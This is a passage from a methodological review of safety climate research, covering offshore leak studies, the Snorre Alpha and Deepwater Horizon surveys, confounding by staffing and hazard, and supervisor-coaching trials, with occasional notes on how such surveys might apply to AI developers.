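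*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) compared results from a company's own survey of working conditions, which had 2,188 respondents on 28 offshore installations, with the number of leaks in the 12 months before and the 12 months after the survey. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in the year after the survey. The scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

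Installations with more leaks in the year before the survey had worse scores, and this link was significant too. As with worker injuries, the scores may therefore add nothing to a prediction based on an installation's own record.

With only 28 installations, the size of the effect is also uncertain, more so than its direction. A study that small would usually miss a correlation as weak as the −0.24 in the injury studies, and would exaggerate it if it did detect it.

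Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues had much more data, with 49,500 respondents in eight rounds of surveys from 2001 to 2015. They tested whether safety climate and psychosocial conditions predict leaks and acute spills, and concluded that their results gave "some support" to the idea. That is a modest conclusion from so many responses, but leaks happen to installations, so the data provide far fewer than 49,500 independent tests.

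Together, the Norwegian studies make it likely that installations with a worse safety climate have more leaks. They are better evidence on process safety than the evidence from the chemical company. They do not show that climate predicts explosions, because most leaks never ignite, and whether a leak ignites depends on factors such as ventilation, gas detectors and luck.

Other researchers have validated climate questionnaires for this industry without testing them against accidents. Studies of petrochemical workers, for example in the United Arab Emirates, mostly report internal tests such as factor structure and Cronbach's alpha. Even those results may not hold for a closely related workforce. In Norway, one model of how the parts of safety climate influence behaviour fitted offshore petroleum workers and hospital staff, but not onshore petroleum workers.

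### Snorre Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

Two offshore accidents allow a comparison between what workers told surveyors beforehand and what came out afterwards.

In 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre Alpha platform, and gas escaped from the seabed below. The gas did not ignite, but the incident came close to being a major accident. Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, and Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compares the survey results with two investigations of the blowout.

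The survey gave a favourable picture of the platform and missed serious weaknesses that the investigations found, including some in Statoil's management system. Antonsen's comparison has since become a standard argument against using surveys to predict accidents.

But the survey and the investigations could both have been right if they described different things. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) blames a business culture that made safety-critical work serve commercial performance. It also credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform. Such a capable crew might well have given favourable and truthful answers about itself and its supervisors. The weakness lay partly in how the company planned and managed the work, which the crew may not have been able to judge. The answers were also about a year old by the time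 of the blowout.

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that BP leased from its owner, Transocean. Eleven crew members died when it exploded on 20 April 2010 and then sank, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). Five weeks earlier, Transocean had brought in Lloyd's Register, an inspection and consulting company, to study safety culture on the rig. Two inspectors held focus groups and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers there from 12 to 16 March, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of *New York Times* reporting.

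Many of the workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, according to Harper's Magazine's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010). They said they often saw unsafe behaviour, and some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. Transocean's summary of the same survey was far more reassuring, describing safety management on the rig as "relatively strong" overall and saying that workers thought highly of the rig's managers.

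Both accounts can be accurate, because workers may like the managers they see every day and still fear what the company will do to someone who reports a mistake. The newspaper and Transocean also each had a reason to be selective, with the newspaper favoring the worst comments and Transocean the best. An AI company that published only a summary of its own survey could be just as selective.

The survey picked up real concerns, but it is harder to say that anyone ignored them, because five weeks is a short time to analyse interviews and change a rig's practices. The survey also covered only part of the organisation that ran the well. Transocean employed 79 of the 126 people aboard on the day of the explosion, and interviews with its workers could reveal little about decisions inside BP.

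As at Texas City, the injury record had been excellent. A Transocean spokesperson said the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident, according to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*. Workers who fear reprisals may hide minor injuries, but even an accurate seven-year record would have been a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

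### Why these cases prove little

The three surveys became well known because an accident followed. To learn how often poor survey results are a false alarm, we would also need the surveys from refineries and rigs that had no accident, but nobody goes back to check those.

Limited evidence suggests that fear of reporting was not unusual. Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea the year before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Its leaked report praised the company's training and communication but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. Those rigs did not suffer a similar disaster. If workers on many rigs are afraid to report mistakes, that fear does little to explain why Deepwater Horizon exploded and the others did not.

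A hypothetical example shows how little researchers can learn from accidents alone. Suppose 1,000 plants survey their staff and 200 get alarming results. Suppose also that the survey predicts danger well, so each of those 200 plants has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and each of the other 800 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The table gives the expected number of accidents over ten years.

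| Survey result | Plants | Yearly chance of a major accident | Expected accidents in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 200 | 4 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Reassuring | 800 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |

Half of the accidents follow a reassuring survey, as at Snorre Alpha, and half follow an alarming one, as at Texas City. Critics and supporters of surveys could therefore each find many accidents to support their case. At least 192 of the 200 plants with alarming results would probably have had no major accident, but the survey would still be worth having because it identifies plants with four times the usual risk.

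A survey this useful would be hard to validate, because its correlation with major accidents over the ten years would be only about 0.10. Researchers would need more than 800 plants to have a good chance of detecting it. Only a handful of frontier AI developers exist, so no study of them could directly test whether safety climate predicts catastrophes.

Hindsight makes the cases look simpler than they were, because investigators know that an accident happened and look for what was wrong. In most large organisations they will find something. According to *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, investigators who settle on poor safety culture as the explanation may stop looking for other causes too early. A survey taken before an accident could therefore disagree with the investigation because the investigators were wrong.

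The cases still show how a survey can fail. Managers can accept bad results and change too little, as at Texas City. Respondents may be unable to see where the danger lies, which could explain Snorre Alpha. A company can also describe mixed results as good, as Transocean did. To find out how often alarming results come before accidents, researchers need surveys from every site, collected before anyone knows which sites will have trouble. The Norwegian programme collects such surveys, so its modest results on leaks deserve more weight than the three accidents.

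## Telling safety climate apart from budget, staffing and job hazard

An ageing oil platform with a small maintenance budget will probably leak more than a new one, and its crew will probably think less of management. Platforms with lower climate scores would then have more leaks even if managers' priorities had no effect on leaks. The same doubt applies to the studies of building sites, chemical plants and hospitals. An outsider has little reason to run a survey that only repeats what is already in financial accounts, staff lists and hazard inspections, since these are harder to slant than opinions.

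### Four ways to confuse resources with climate

Suppose hospital wards with more nurses have better climate scores and fewer medication errors. At least four explanations would fit, and several could be true at once.

Staffing may affect both safety climate and errors. Nurses on a well-staffed ward have more time to check doses, so they make fewer errors, and they are less exhausted, so they think better of their managers. Staffing would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes climate and errors look more closely connected than they are.

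Staffing may also affect errors through climate. With enough nurses on duty, a manager can insist on double checks during a busy shift. Staff see that safety comes first, so they make fewer errors. Climate is then a mediator, a link in the causal chain between staffing and errors. Alternatively, a manager who puts safety first may push for more nurses, which would make staffing the mediator between climate and errors.

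The questionnaire may ask about staffing. The AHRQ hospital survey, for example, has a staffing dimension that covers whether there are enough staff to handle the workload. A ward that is short of nurses will score badly on it whatever its managers' priorities, so a total score partly measures headcount, which is another case of contamination.

Finally, staff may treat spending as evidence of priority. Zohar and Luria ask workers whether top management quickly corrects any safety hazard, "even if it's costly", and workers can hardly answer that without thinking about money. This overlap between climate and budget is legitimate, because a manager who pays for an expensive repair shows what matters to them. But spending can mislead, because a very rich company can pay for a large safety team without giving up anything it wants, and the leader of the Texas City refinery cared about safety but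 could not get the money. Some kinds of spending may also impress staff more than others. *Safety investments and safety climate in construction sites*, based on interviews in Singapore, reports that different kinds of safety spending had different effects on climate.

### What statistical control can and cannot do

Researchers usually try to solve the problem by comparing wards, sites or companies that have the same resources. The partial correlation does this with a formula. If C is climate, I is incidents and S is staffing, the correlation between climate and incidents among groups with equal staffing is

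r_CI·S = (r_CI − r_CS × r_IS) / √((1 − r_CS²)(1 − r_IS²))

In an invented example, climate correlates with incidents at −0.24, the average from the prospective injury studies. Climate correlates with staffing at 0.50, and staffing correlates with incidents at −0.35. The formula gives

(−0.24 − 0.50 × −0.35) / √(0.75 × 0.8775) = −0.065 / 0.811 = −0.08

So climate would be almost unrelated to incidents among equally staffed wards. Researchers would need about 1,200 wards to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, compared with about 130 for a correlation of −0.24.

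If staffing is a common cause, −0.08 is the right answer, and most of the original correlation was really about staffing.

If managers' priorities determine staffing, −0.08 badly understates their effect. A regression on the same invented figures splits the −0.24 into about −0.15 that runs through staffing and −0.09 that takes other routes, and both are effects of the managers' priorities. An analyst who holds staffing constant discards the −0.15, which is the larger part of the effect, and wrongly concludes that priorities hardly matter.

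The damage is smaller if staffing affects incidents through climate. If all of staffing's effect worked this way, staffing would correlate with incidents at only 0.50 × −0.24, or −0.12, and controlling for it would weaken the climate correlation from −0.24 to −0.21. Some of the real link disappears because controlling for staffing removes the differences in climate that staffing created, along with the incidents those differences prevented.

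An unreliable survey makes this worse. If the group averages had a reliability of 0.50, like those of the ten-person teams in the earlier invented AI company, the climate correlation would shrink to −0.14 even though only climate affected the outcome. Staffing would act as a second, indirect measure of the true climate, so some of climate's effect would appear to come from staffing.

The formula gives the same result whichever account is true, so a researcher has to choose between them using other evidence, such as how staffing decisions get made. If a law fixes the number of nurses per patient, for example, a manager's commitment cannot be the reason one ward has more of them. Contamination is simpler to fix, because the researcher can take the staffing questions out of the climate score and analyse them separately.

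How much confounding matters also depends on what the score is for. A regulator that only wants to know which hospitals are riskier can use a confounded score, provided it doesn't already have the staffing figures. But improving a hospital's climate will make it safer only if climate itself affects safety.

### Nurses' working conditions and patient deaths

Olds and colleagues (2017) put safety climate and nurses' general working conditions into the same analysis. They matched a survey of 27,009 nurses at 600 hospitals in California, Florida, New Jersey and Pennsylvania with the discharge records of 852,974 surgical patients. The climate measure used seven items from the AHRQ survey, and 39 per cent of the nurses they approached responded, according to Vikan and colleagues.

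The table shows how much lower the odds of dying in hospital were when a score was one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average hospital and one that scores higher than 84 per cent of the others.

| Analysis | Safety climate | Work environment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate alone | 7.7% lower | |
| Work environment alone | | 8.1% lower |
| Both together | 2.9% lower (not significant) | 6.0% lower (significant) |

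Safety climate and the work environment predicted deaths about equally well when each was analyzed alone. When they were analyzed together, most of the effect of safety climate disappeared, while the work environment kept most of its effect. Olds and colleagues conclude that safety climate does not predict deaths beyond what the work environment already predicts, and that hospitals should concentrate on improving the environment.

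The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The published p-value implies a margin of error for climate in the joint analysis from about 8 per cent lower odds to 3 per cent higher. That range includes both no effect and the full original 7.7 per cent reduction. Chance could also easily produce the gap between 2.9 and 6.0 per cent.

The published figures also imply that the two measures correlated at roughly 0.8 across hospitals, so they ranked the hospitals in much the same order. The same nurses supplied both, and a nurse who is unhappy with the hospital will probably rate it poorly on everything. If two measures are this similar, the more reliable one tends to look like the stronger predictor when both are analysed together, whether or not it is the real cause. The climate measure had only seven items, so it may well have been the less reliable of the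 two.

Another difficulty is that the "work environment" measure combines staffing with something close to climate. Linda Aiken, one of the researchers, explained in Relias Media's *Nurse Work Environment the Key to Patient Safety* that the measure has five subscales, of which staffing adequacy matters most to nurses' overall ratings. She added that each extra patient per nurse is associated with about 7 per cent higher mortality. But the measure also covers matters such as support from managers, which overlaps with management commitment. Olds and colleagues compared climate with this measure, and holding it constant may have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

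Other researchers don't always separate safety climate from staffing either. The review *Nursing Work Environments and Patient Safety in Older Adults*, citing Olds and colleagues, links lower mortality to supportive management, adequate staffing and a better safety climate in a single sentence.

*The association of patient safety climate and nurse-related organizational factors* (2013) used answers from 1,630 nurses in 132 units of 35 Swiss hospitals. It allowed for staffing, skill mix, the work environment and "implicit rationing", which means that nurses leave out necessary care because they lack time or colleagues. Safety climate did not significantly predict any of seven outcomes, which included medication errors, falls, infections and patient satisfaction. Rationing predicted four of them. With more rationing, the odds that nurses reported medication errors were about 2.5 times as high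 and the odds for bloodstream infections were three times as high, although the margins of error were wide (1.1 to 5.7 for medication errors).

Rationing could be a result of the climate. Where managers put safety first, nurses who are running late may know which checks they must never skip. If so, controlling for rationing removes part of climate's effect. But climate predicted none of the seven outcomes, even though nurses reported both the climate and six of those outcomes, and same-source bias should have exaggerated the link. The Swiss researchers want to repeat the test with a more reliable outcome, such as deaths within 30 days.

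The two hospital studies show that hospital researchers have not yet demonstrated an effect of safety climate separate from that of staffing. They do not show that climate and staffing are the same thing, but a regulator with good staffing data could not assume that a climate survey would add much.

### The danger of the job

Like thin staffing, dangerous work can both cause injuries and lower safety climate scores. Roofers get hurt more often than accountants, and they may also think worse of their managers because they see people get hurt.

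Smith, Huang and colleagues (2006), in *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries*, tested this with data from an American insurer. They had climate surveys from 33 companies, ranging from builders and metalworkers to retailers and a property manager, and compared each company's average score with its workers' injury claims over the previous two years. They then adjusted for the national injury rate in each company's industry. The figures below are regression coefficients, and a negative coefficient means companies with better climates had fewer claims.

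| Measure of injuries | Climate alone | Allowing for industry hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 employees | −0.47 | −0.05 |
| Claims per 100,000 hours worked | −0.43 | −0.05 |
| Claims per $1 million of payroll | −0.37 | −0.06 |

All three links were significant before the adjustment and practically vanished after it. The test statistics imply unadjusted correlations of about −0.5, much stronger than the −0.29 that Beus and colleagues found for groups in retrospective studies. Combining safe and dangerous industries in one sample may have inflated the unadjusted correlations.

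Smith and colleagues give two reasons not to dismiss safety climate on this evidence. First, they may have adjusted too much, because an industry's injury rate depends partly on how its companies treat safety. If construction companies generally neglect safety, the national rate for construction includes the resulting injuries, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect of poor climate. Second, 33 companies are too few to rule out a substantial effect. For claims per 100 employees, the margin of error after the adjustment runs from about −0.36 to 0.26, so the effect could still be three quarters as large as it was before the adjustment.

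The original correlations may not be very reliable either. Across the 16 industry groups that Smith and colleagues list, those with better average climates had slightly more claims per 100 workers (a correlation of about 0.2), the reverse of the result for companies. The property management company had the best climate score, 5.7 out of 6, but also a high claims rate. The claims also came before the survey, so injuries could have lowered the scores.

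Even so, the study is a good reason not to compare raw climate scores across industries. Smith and colleagues also describe a 2004 study of 45 workplaces by Swaen's team, in which workers' freedom to make decisions seemed to affect their risk of injury until the researchers adjusted for the type of job and other differences between workers. Frontier AI developers are easier to compare because they do similar work, but teams within one company do different work. For example, a group that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has a more dangerous job than the group that handles billing.

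Some questionnaires make the problem worse by asking directly about danger. Beus and colleagues found questions about job risk in half of the contaminated questionnaires they rated. In studies that compared scores with earlier injuries, workers' ratings of job risk were more strongly related to injuries than climate was.

| Unit | Job-risk items | Safety climate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −0.23 (7 samples, 3,979 people) | −0.16 |
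| Groups | −0.47 (3 samples, 28 groups) | −0.29 |

The group-level result comes from only 28 groups, so its exact size is unreliable. Its direction is unsurprising, since people who have watched a colleague get hurt know that the job is dangerous.

Not all irrelevant questions strengthen the link with injuries. For example, workers' personal attitudes to safety were less strongly linked to their earlier injuries (−0.09) than climate was. Beus and colleagues also point out that a worker's sense of risk may partly reflect climate, because careless colleagues make a job more dangerous.

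### The case for a separate effect of climate

Contamination by off-topic survey items cannot explain the main evidence that climate predicts injuries. On average, only 4 per cent of the items in the prospective studies were off topic, compared with 28 per cent in the retrospective studies of groups. Questions about danger therefore contribute little to the average correlation of −0.24 or to the −0.30 for management commitment.

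Even a survey that asks only well-chosen questions about management can be confounded. Workers on a hazardous site could give management lower marks because the site is hazardous.

A 2000 study by Zohar comes closer to ruling it out. According to Smith and colleagues, Zohar compared work groups within a single metal-processing plant, so differences in wealth between companies could not explain the results. Three safety experts rated the dangers around each group, and supervisors rated the risk of each job. After allowing for these ratings, Zohar still found that groups with a better safety climate had fewer minor injuries.

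Smith and colleagues complain that Zohar did not publish the result without the adjustment for hazard, so readers cannot tell how much hazard mattered. Zohar's study also covered only one plant, and the injuries were minor. But its design suits the question much better than a comparison of 33 companies in a dozen industries, and its result supports the view that climate has some effect of its own.

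### Studies that count the money

Few climate researchers record what an employer spends. Feng and Teo did so for building projects in *Safety Investment and Safety Performance of Building Projects in Singapore*. They observe that earlier studies had not settled whether more spending makes sites safer, though people commonly assume it does.

Job hazard could be one reason for the disagreement. Contractors probably spend more on dangerous projects, and dangerous projects have more accidents, so safety spending can look useless. For example, if hazard correlated at 0.50 with both spending and accidents, and spending and accidents did not correlate with each other, the partial correlation formula would give a correlation of −0.33 between them among equally hazardous projects. Statistical control can therefore reveal an effect as well as shrink one. *The moderated effect of safety investment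 on safety performance* reports a result of this kind. After the researchers controlled for hazard, higher spending was associated with better safety, and the effect was stronger on more hazardous projects.

Feng, Teo and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the interactive effects of safety investments, safety culture and project hazard*, studied safety spending and safety culture together in 47 completed building projects. Projects had better safety records when they spent more on safety, had a better safety culture or involved less hazard. Safety culture mediated the effect of voluntary spending, which is spending beyond what the rules require, so an analyst who treated spending and culture as rival explanations would misunderstand both.

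The effect of safety spending also seems to depend on safety culture, since buying harnesses prevents falls only if workers wear them. *Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects* reports that basic safety spending prevented more accidents where the culture was better and the hazard higher, and might not have helped at all where both were low. If this is right, safety can't be divided into a share due to money and a share due to culture, because the effect of each depends on the other.

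These findings are suggestive at best. Both analyses used 47 completed projects, probably the same ones, which is a small sample for testing how three factors combine. Because the projects were already finished, the people who rated the culture probably knew how many accidents there had been. Mediation analysis also requires assuming the order of causes, so it cannot establish whether spending improved the culture or whether managers who already cared about safety chose to spend more.

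### What goes with a good climate score

*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) pooled 136 studies to examine what safety climate scores depend on. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in individual workers' scores each of six factors accounts for when all six are analysed together. In total, they account for 43 per cent.

| Factor | Correlation with climate score | Share of variation |
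|---|---|---|
| General opinion of the organisation | 0.58 | 18% |
| Leadership | 0.48 | 9% |
| Hazardous environment | −0.34 | 7% |
| Co-workers' influence | 0.37 | 5% |
| Job resources | 0.35 | 3% |
| Job demands | −0.23 | 1% |

Hazard affects climate scores but does not dominate them, which is mildly reassuring. The figures are less informative about money, because none of the six factors is a record of spending or staffing. The term "job resources", as He and colleagues use it, means workers' control over their jobs and freedom to decide how to do them, not budget or headcount.

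Job demands are probably the closest thing to understaffing, since people in a short-handed team have more to do. If staffing correlated with climate at 0.23, controlling for it would reduce climate's correlation with incidents from −0.24 to about −0.17, so most of the link would remain. In the invented example, staffing correlated with climate at 0.50, and controlling for it reduced the link to −0.08. The 0.23 figure is only a rough guide, because heavy demands can have other causes.

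Hazard also correlated more strongly with scores from general questionnaires (−0.36) than with scores from those written for one industry (−0.18). Perhaps people respond to vague statements about "safety" by reporting how dangerous their work is rather than what managers do, and more specific statements make this less likely. Only six studies measured hazard, so the difference could easily be chance, but it is a point in favour of tailoring questions to AI developers.

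Climate scores may also reflect how well workers get on with their supervisors and teams. Workers' relationships with their supervisors correlated with climate scores at 0.73, and relationships with their teams at 0.68, which are among the largest figures in the analysis. Respondents therefore seem to find it hard to separate a supervisor's commitment to safety from their own relationship with that supervisor, a distinction Zohar and Luria make. A researcher who controlled for budget and staffing but not for general goodwill might still conclude that a manager is committed to safety when workers simply like that manager.

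Most of the pooled studies measured everything at one time, so the correlations do not establish what causes what. The results for whole groups are also limited, with only three samples covering hazard. In those samples, more hazardous workplaces had *better* climates (0.32), the opposite of the result for individuals. He et al. treat the two figures as about the same, so the sign may be a mistake, although employers who do dangerous work might also take more care.

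### How to separate them

A questionnaire can help separate safety climate from resources by asking about choices. "My team has enough people to finish its safety tests" measures resources. "My manager delays a release when safety tests are unfinished" measures priorities, because it describes a conflict between safety and the release schedule. An understaffed team whose manager delays the launch would score low on the first statement and high on the second, while a well-staffed team whose manager launches anyway would show the opposite pattern. Surveyors should score the two statements separately, because averaging them would make these teams look alike.

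Resources can still affect how people answer questions about their manager's choices. A team with plenty of staff rarely has to choose between a deadline and a test, so its members have seen less evidence of what their manager would do, and their favourable answers may be little more than guesses.

Researchers also need spending and headcount from records, because the same mood can affect a respondent's opinions of both staffing and managers. They should record these figures before and after the survey. If staffing rises after the arrival of a new manager who is strongly committed to safety, the increase is probably part of that manager's effect, and the analyst should not control for it. If a company-wide hiring freeze shrinks every team before the survey, staffing is more plausibly a cause of both worse scores and more incidents.

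Comparing teams that share a budget, as Zohar did within one plant, removes many differences without the need to measure them. The analyst subtracts the company's average from each team's climate score and incident rate, then checks whether teams with better climates than the company average also have fewer incidents. The analyst still needs to adjust for job hazard, because teams in the same company can do very different work.

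This comparison is little help to an outsider who wants to judge an AI company's executives. Every team has the same executives, so subtracting the company average removes their influence along with the budget's. The remaining differences between teams are evidence about team leads. To learn about executives, researchers would have to follow several companies over time and look for cases where the budget or the leadership changed without the other, such as a new chief executive who inherits the old safety budget, or a budget cut under a chief executive who stays.

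## Experiments that changed safety climate

In an experiment, researchers can try to change the safety climate while leaving resources alone. If they only observe companies, they have to wait for a budget or a chief executive to change. For example, a factory could choose half of its supervisors at random and coach them to put safety first. All the teams would still share one budget and the same executives, and the coached teams could be better staffed than the others only by chance. If accidents then fell only in the coached teams, resources would be an unlikely explanation.

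Such an experiment would show that coaching prevents accidents, but not necessarily that a better safety climate does. If a coached supervisor hands out earplugs every morning, more of the crew will wear them, and the crew will probably also rate the supervisor's commitment to safety higher. The earplugs might have protected the crew just as well if nobody's opinion had changed.

### Feedback to supervisors

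*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports an experiment in a metal-processing plant. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. In 18 work groups, the supervisor received a weekly figure for how often safety had come up in these conversations. Section managers saw the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a high priority. Another 18 groups served as controls.

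*A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a trial in which the share of conversations about safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent and the share of workers wearing earplugs rose from 25 to 73 per cent. Both gains remained five months later. Climate scores also rose and minor injuries fell, so the trial covers all three kinds of outcome: behaviour, injuries and survey answers.

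Accounts of the control groups differ, however. Beckel and colleagues write that injuries in these groups increased significantly, but Zohar and Luria (2003) write in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that the controls did not change. An unexplained increase among the controls would make the other groups look better by comparison. Beckel and colleagues also call the trial quasi-experimental, which usually means the researcher did not assign the groups at random.

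*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomized experiment at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. A random number generator split the company's 26 teams into two groups of 13. One supervisor, who was about to retire, refused to take part, and the researchers swapped his team for another. Students phoned workers at random times and asked what had seemed important to their supervisor in their last conversation. Supervisors in one group then saw a bar chart of their own team's answers about safety, speed and teamwork, and set themselves targets. They had two of these 30- to 45-minute sessions, six weeks apart.

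The last column of the table subtracts the change in the control teams from the change in the feedback teams.

| Measure (scale) | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's emphasis on safety (1–3) | 1.84, 2.78 | 1.68, 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Supervisor's emphasis on speed (1–3) | 2.27, 1.41 | 2.38, 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 | +0.51 |
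| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Perceived workload (1–5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 | +1.92 |

The audit result is the most convincing because the two outside consultants who scored the teams did not know which supervisors had received feedback. Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries. They planned to return a year later to see whether the gains lasted, but had to cancel because the company changed owners.

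The fall in perceived workload complicates the result. Budget and staffing may have stayed the same, but workers whose supervisors talked less about speed also felt less pressed. Zohar and Polachek did not report how much the teams produced. If the teams produced less, the company gave up some output for safer work, which would still be a real change in priorities.

At least one set of published figures also looks wrong. The feedback teams' average emphasis on teamwork reportedly started at 0.77, on a scale whose lowest value is 1. Because this is a single trial with an apparent error, it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact size of its effects.

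Zohar and Luria's 2003 paper describes three further trials, at an oil refinery, a plant making pasta and baked goods, and a dairy. Zohar and Luria report no control groups, so other changes at these companies could explain the improvements. Trained observers recorded the workers' behaviour, which makes the results more informative than survey scores alone. In the refining section, unsafe behaviour fell from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. The observers there checked precautions such as electrical grounding and spark-free tools, so this trial came closer than the others to measuring process safety, although it did not count leaks or fires.

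### Coaching construction foremen

Pete Kines, who also led the work on the Nordic questionnaire, published a similar trial with colleagues in 2010. *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*, a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes their work with seven foremen and their crews at four Danish building sites. Four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks and regular feedback on how often they talked about safety. The other three were controls and knew only that researchers were measuring what they talked about.

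The researchers made 22,077 observations of whether guard rails, ladders, walkways and other things on site met safety requirements. The share that met them rose by 7 per cent in one coached group and 12 per cent in the other, with no significant trend in the three control groups. Railings and coverings improved most, by 84 per cent. The trial measured working conditions and behaviour directly, but not injuries.

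Safety climate scores hardly changed. Only one of the two coached groups improved, and on only one of seven dimensions. With 14 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant improvement about three times in ten. The researchers had only 105 completed questionnaires, so they could easily have missed a real change. But the foremen may also have made the sites safer by getting railings put up, which prevent falls regardless of what the crew thinks of management.

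The trial was also smaller than its large number of observations suggests. Only two groups were coached, so one unusually keen foreman could account for much of the difference. EU-OSHA acknowledges that nobody tested whether the results carry over to other sites, yet it asserts that better communication "will always improve safety at any given workplace", which this trial cannot support.

### Executives on hospital wards

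Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a programme that sent executives to the wards, whereas the hospital studies described earlier mostly compared wards as they were. They recruited 92 American hospitals and picked 24 at random for the programme, leaving 68 as controls. The chief executive and other senior managers watched staff at work, held meetings about safety concerns, and then decided with local managers which problems to fix. The programme ran for 18 months, and the main results cover 19 hospitals.

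On average, the programme lowered nurses' ratings of how much performance had improved, compared with the control hospitals. These ratings were the only outcome, so the trial cannot show whether patients came to more or less harm. Only 52 per cent of staff responded to the survey before the programme and 39 per cent after, and 20 of the control hospitals did not complete the second survey.

The visits and meetings produced a list of 1,245 safety problems from 56 work areas. Ratings improved where a larger share of the solved problems were easy to solve, and where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. Tucker and Singer conclude that executives' presence helped only when it led to action. This is plausible, but the hospitals chose which problems to solve, so the areas that solved many easy ones may simply have had better managers.

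Other evidence on such visits is mixed. Tucker and Singer describe a group of seven hospitals, only two of which continued the visits for three years. Those two reported better climate scores, and nobody reported what happened at the other five. In a randomised trial, *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, the researchers expected the benefits to spread to staff who had not met the executives, but according to Tucker and Singer, only staff who took part in a visit improved their ratings.

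A larger British programme, the Safer Patients Initiative, also did little to improve staff survey results. Its first evaluation compared four hospitals with 18 controls, and only one of 11 survey measures favoured the programme, according to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*. *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* reports that this measure was organisational climate. Organisational climate is broader than safety climate and includes communication, innovation and staff involvement.

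Norwegian results look better. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* describes a programme at Haukeland University Hospital that included surgical checklists. Staff ratings of hospital managers' support for patient safety rose from 2.83 in 2009 to 3.15 in 2017. However, other changes at the hospital over those eight years may have contributed to the rise, and these are again survey scores.

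### What the reviews found

*A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* (2019) covers 19 studies, of which 17 reported significantly higher climate scores after the intervention. That success rate may be inflated by unpublished failures, because some of the smaller studies would probably have missed the effect even if all 19 programmes had worked. Ten studies were before-and-after comparisons without random assignment. All 19 programmes involved communication or training, but only five also tried to improve the physical work.

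The number of studies reviewers find depends on how they search. Zohar and Polachek looked for published climate interventions and found none, although Zohar had published one in 2002.

In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) set a higher standard by including only studies that measured injuries or a relevant substitute. They analysed 100 studies of many kinds of safety measure and rated about a third as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low. Programmes to improve safety climate had modest effects over short follow-up periods. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, prevented injuries more effectively, especially when no one had to decide to use them.

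Dyreborg and colleagues searched only up to July 2015, but later reviews have done little to strengthen the case for climate programmes. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety, Work Environment* found three climate interventions and judged the evidence insufficient to guide policy. Beckel and colleagues are more optimistic and call leadership programmes a "powerful tool" for improving climate. But the leadership trials they describe date from 2002 to 2019, so their optimism is not based on a new generation of experiments.

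Few of the trials can show whether improvements last. Beckel and colleagues describe a nursing home trial that trained supervisors to support employees' family lives. Staff complied better with safety rules after six months, but not after twelve.

Evidence on recorded accidents is even scarcer. The most striking result in the review by Beckel and colleagues is an 81 per cent fall in derailments and other incidents at a railway after a programme of peer feedback and leadership development. But the programme also found and fixed safety problems, which could have prevented derailments even if safety climate had not changed. At a Danish industrial plant, lost-time injuries fell after a safety programme, but the fall was not statistically significant.

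### From supervisors to executives

The trials that measured behaviour or working conditions mostly changed how first-line supervisors deal with small teams, so outsiders cannot assume that the results apply to an AI developer's executives.

Before the trial, Zohar and Polachek removed from their audit checklist every risk that depended on senior management, which left 13 items that the teams could control. The audit scores could therefore have risen by nearly two points even if top managers had refused to replace any dangerous machines. This was a fair test of supervisors, but the result is not evidence about top managers. Zohar and Polachek acknowledge that their feedback reached only the lowest level of management, and they expect that changing senior managers would affect the levels below them.

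A 2005 survey of factories offers some support for that expectation. Zohar and Luria found that company climate was related to safe behaviour only through the climate of work groups. If so, supervisors are the right people to coach to get workers to wear earplugs. But an executive at an AI developer can approve a release directly, and a team lead's good habits may not prevent the resulting harm.

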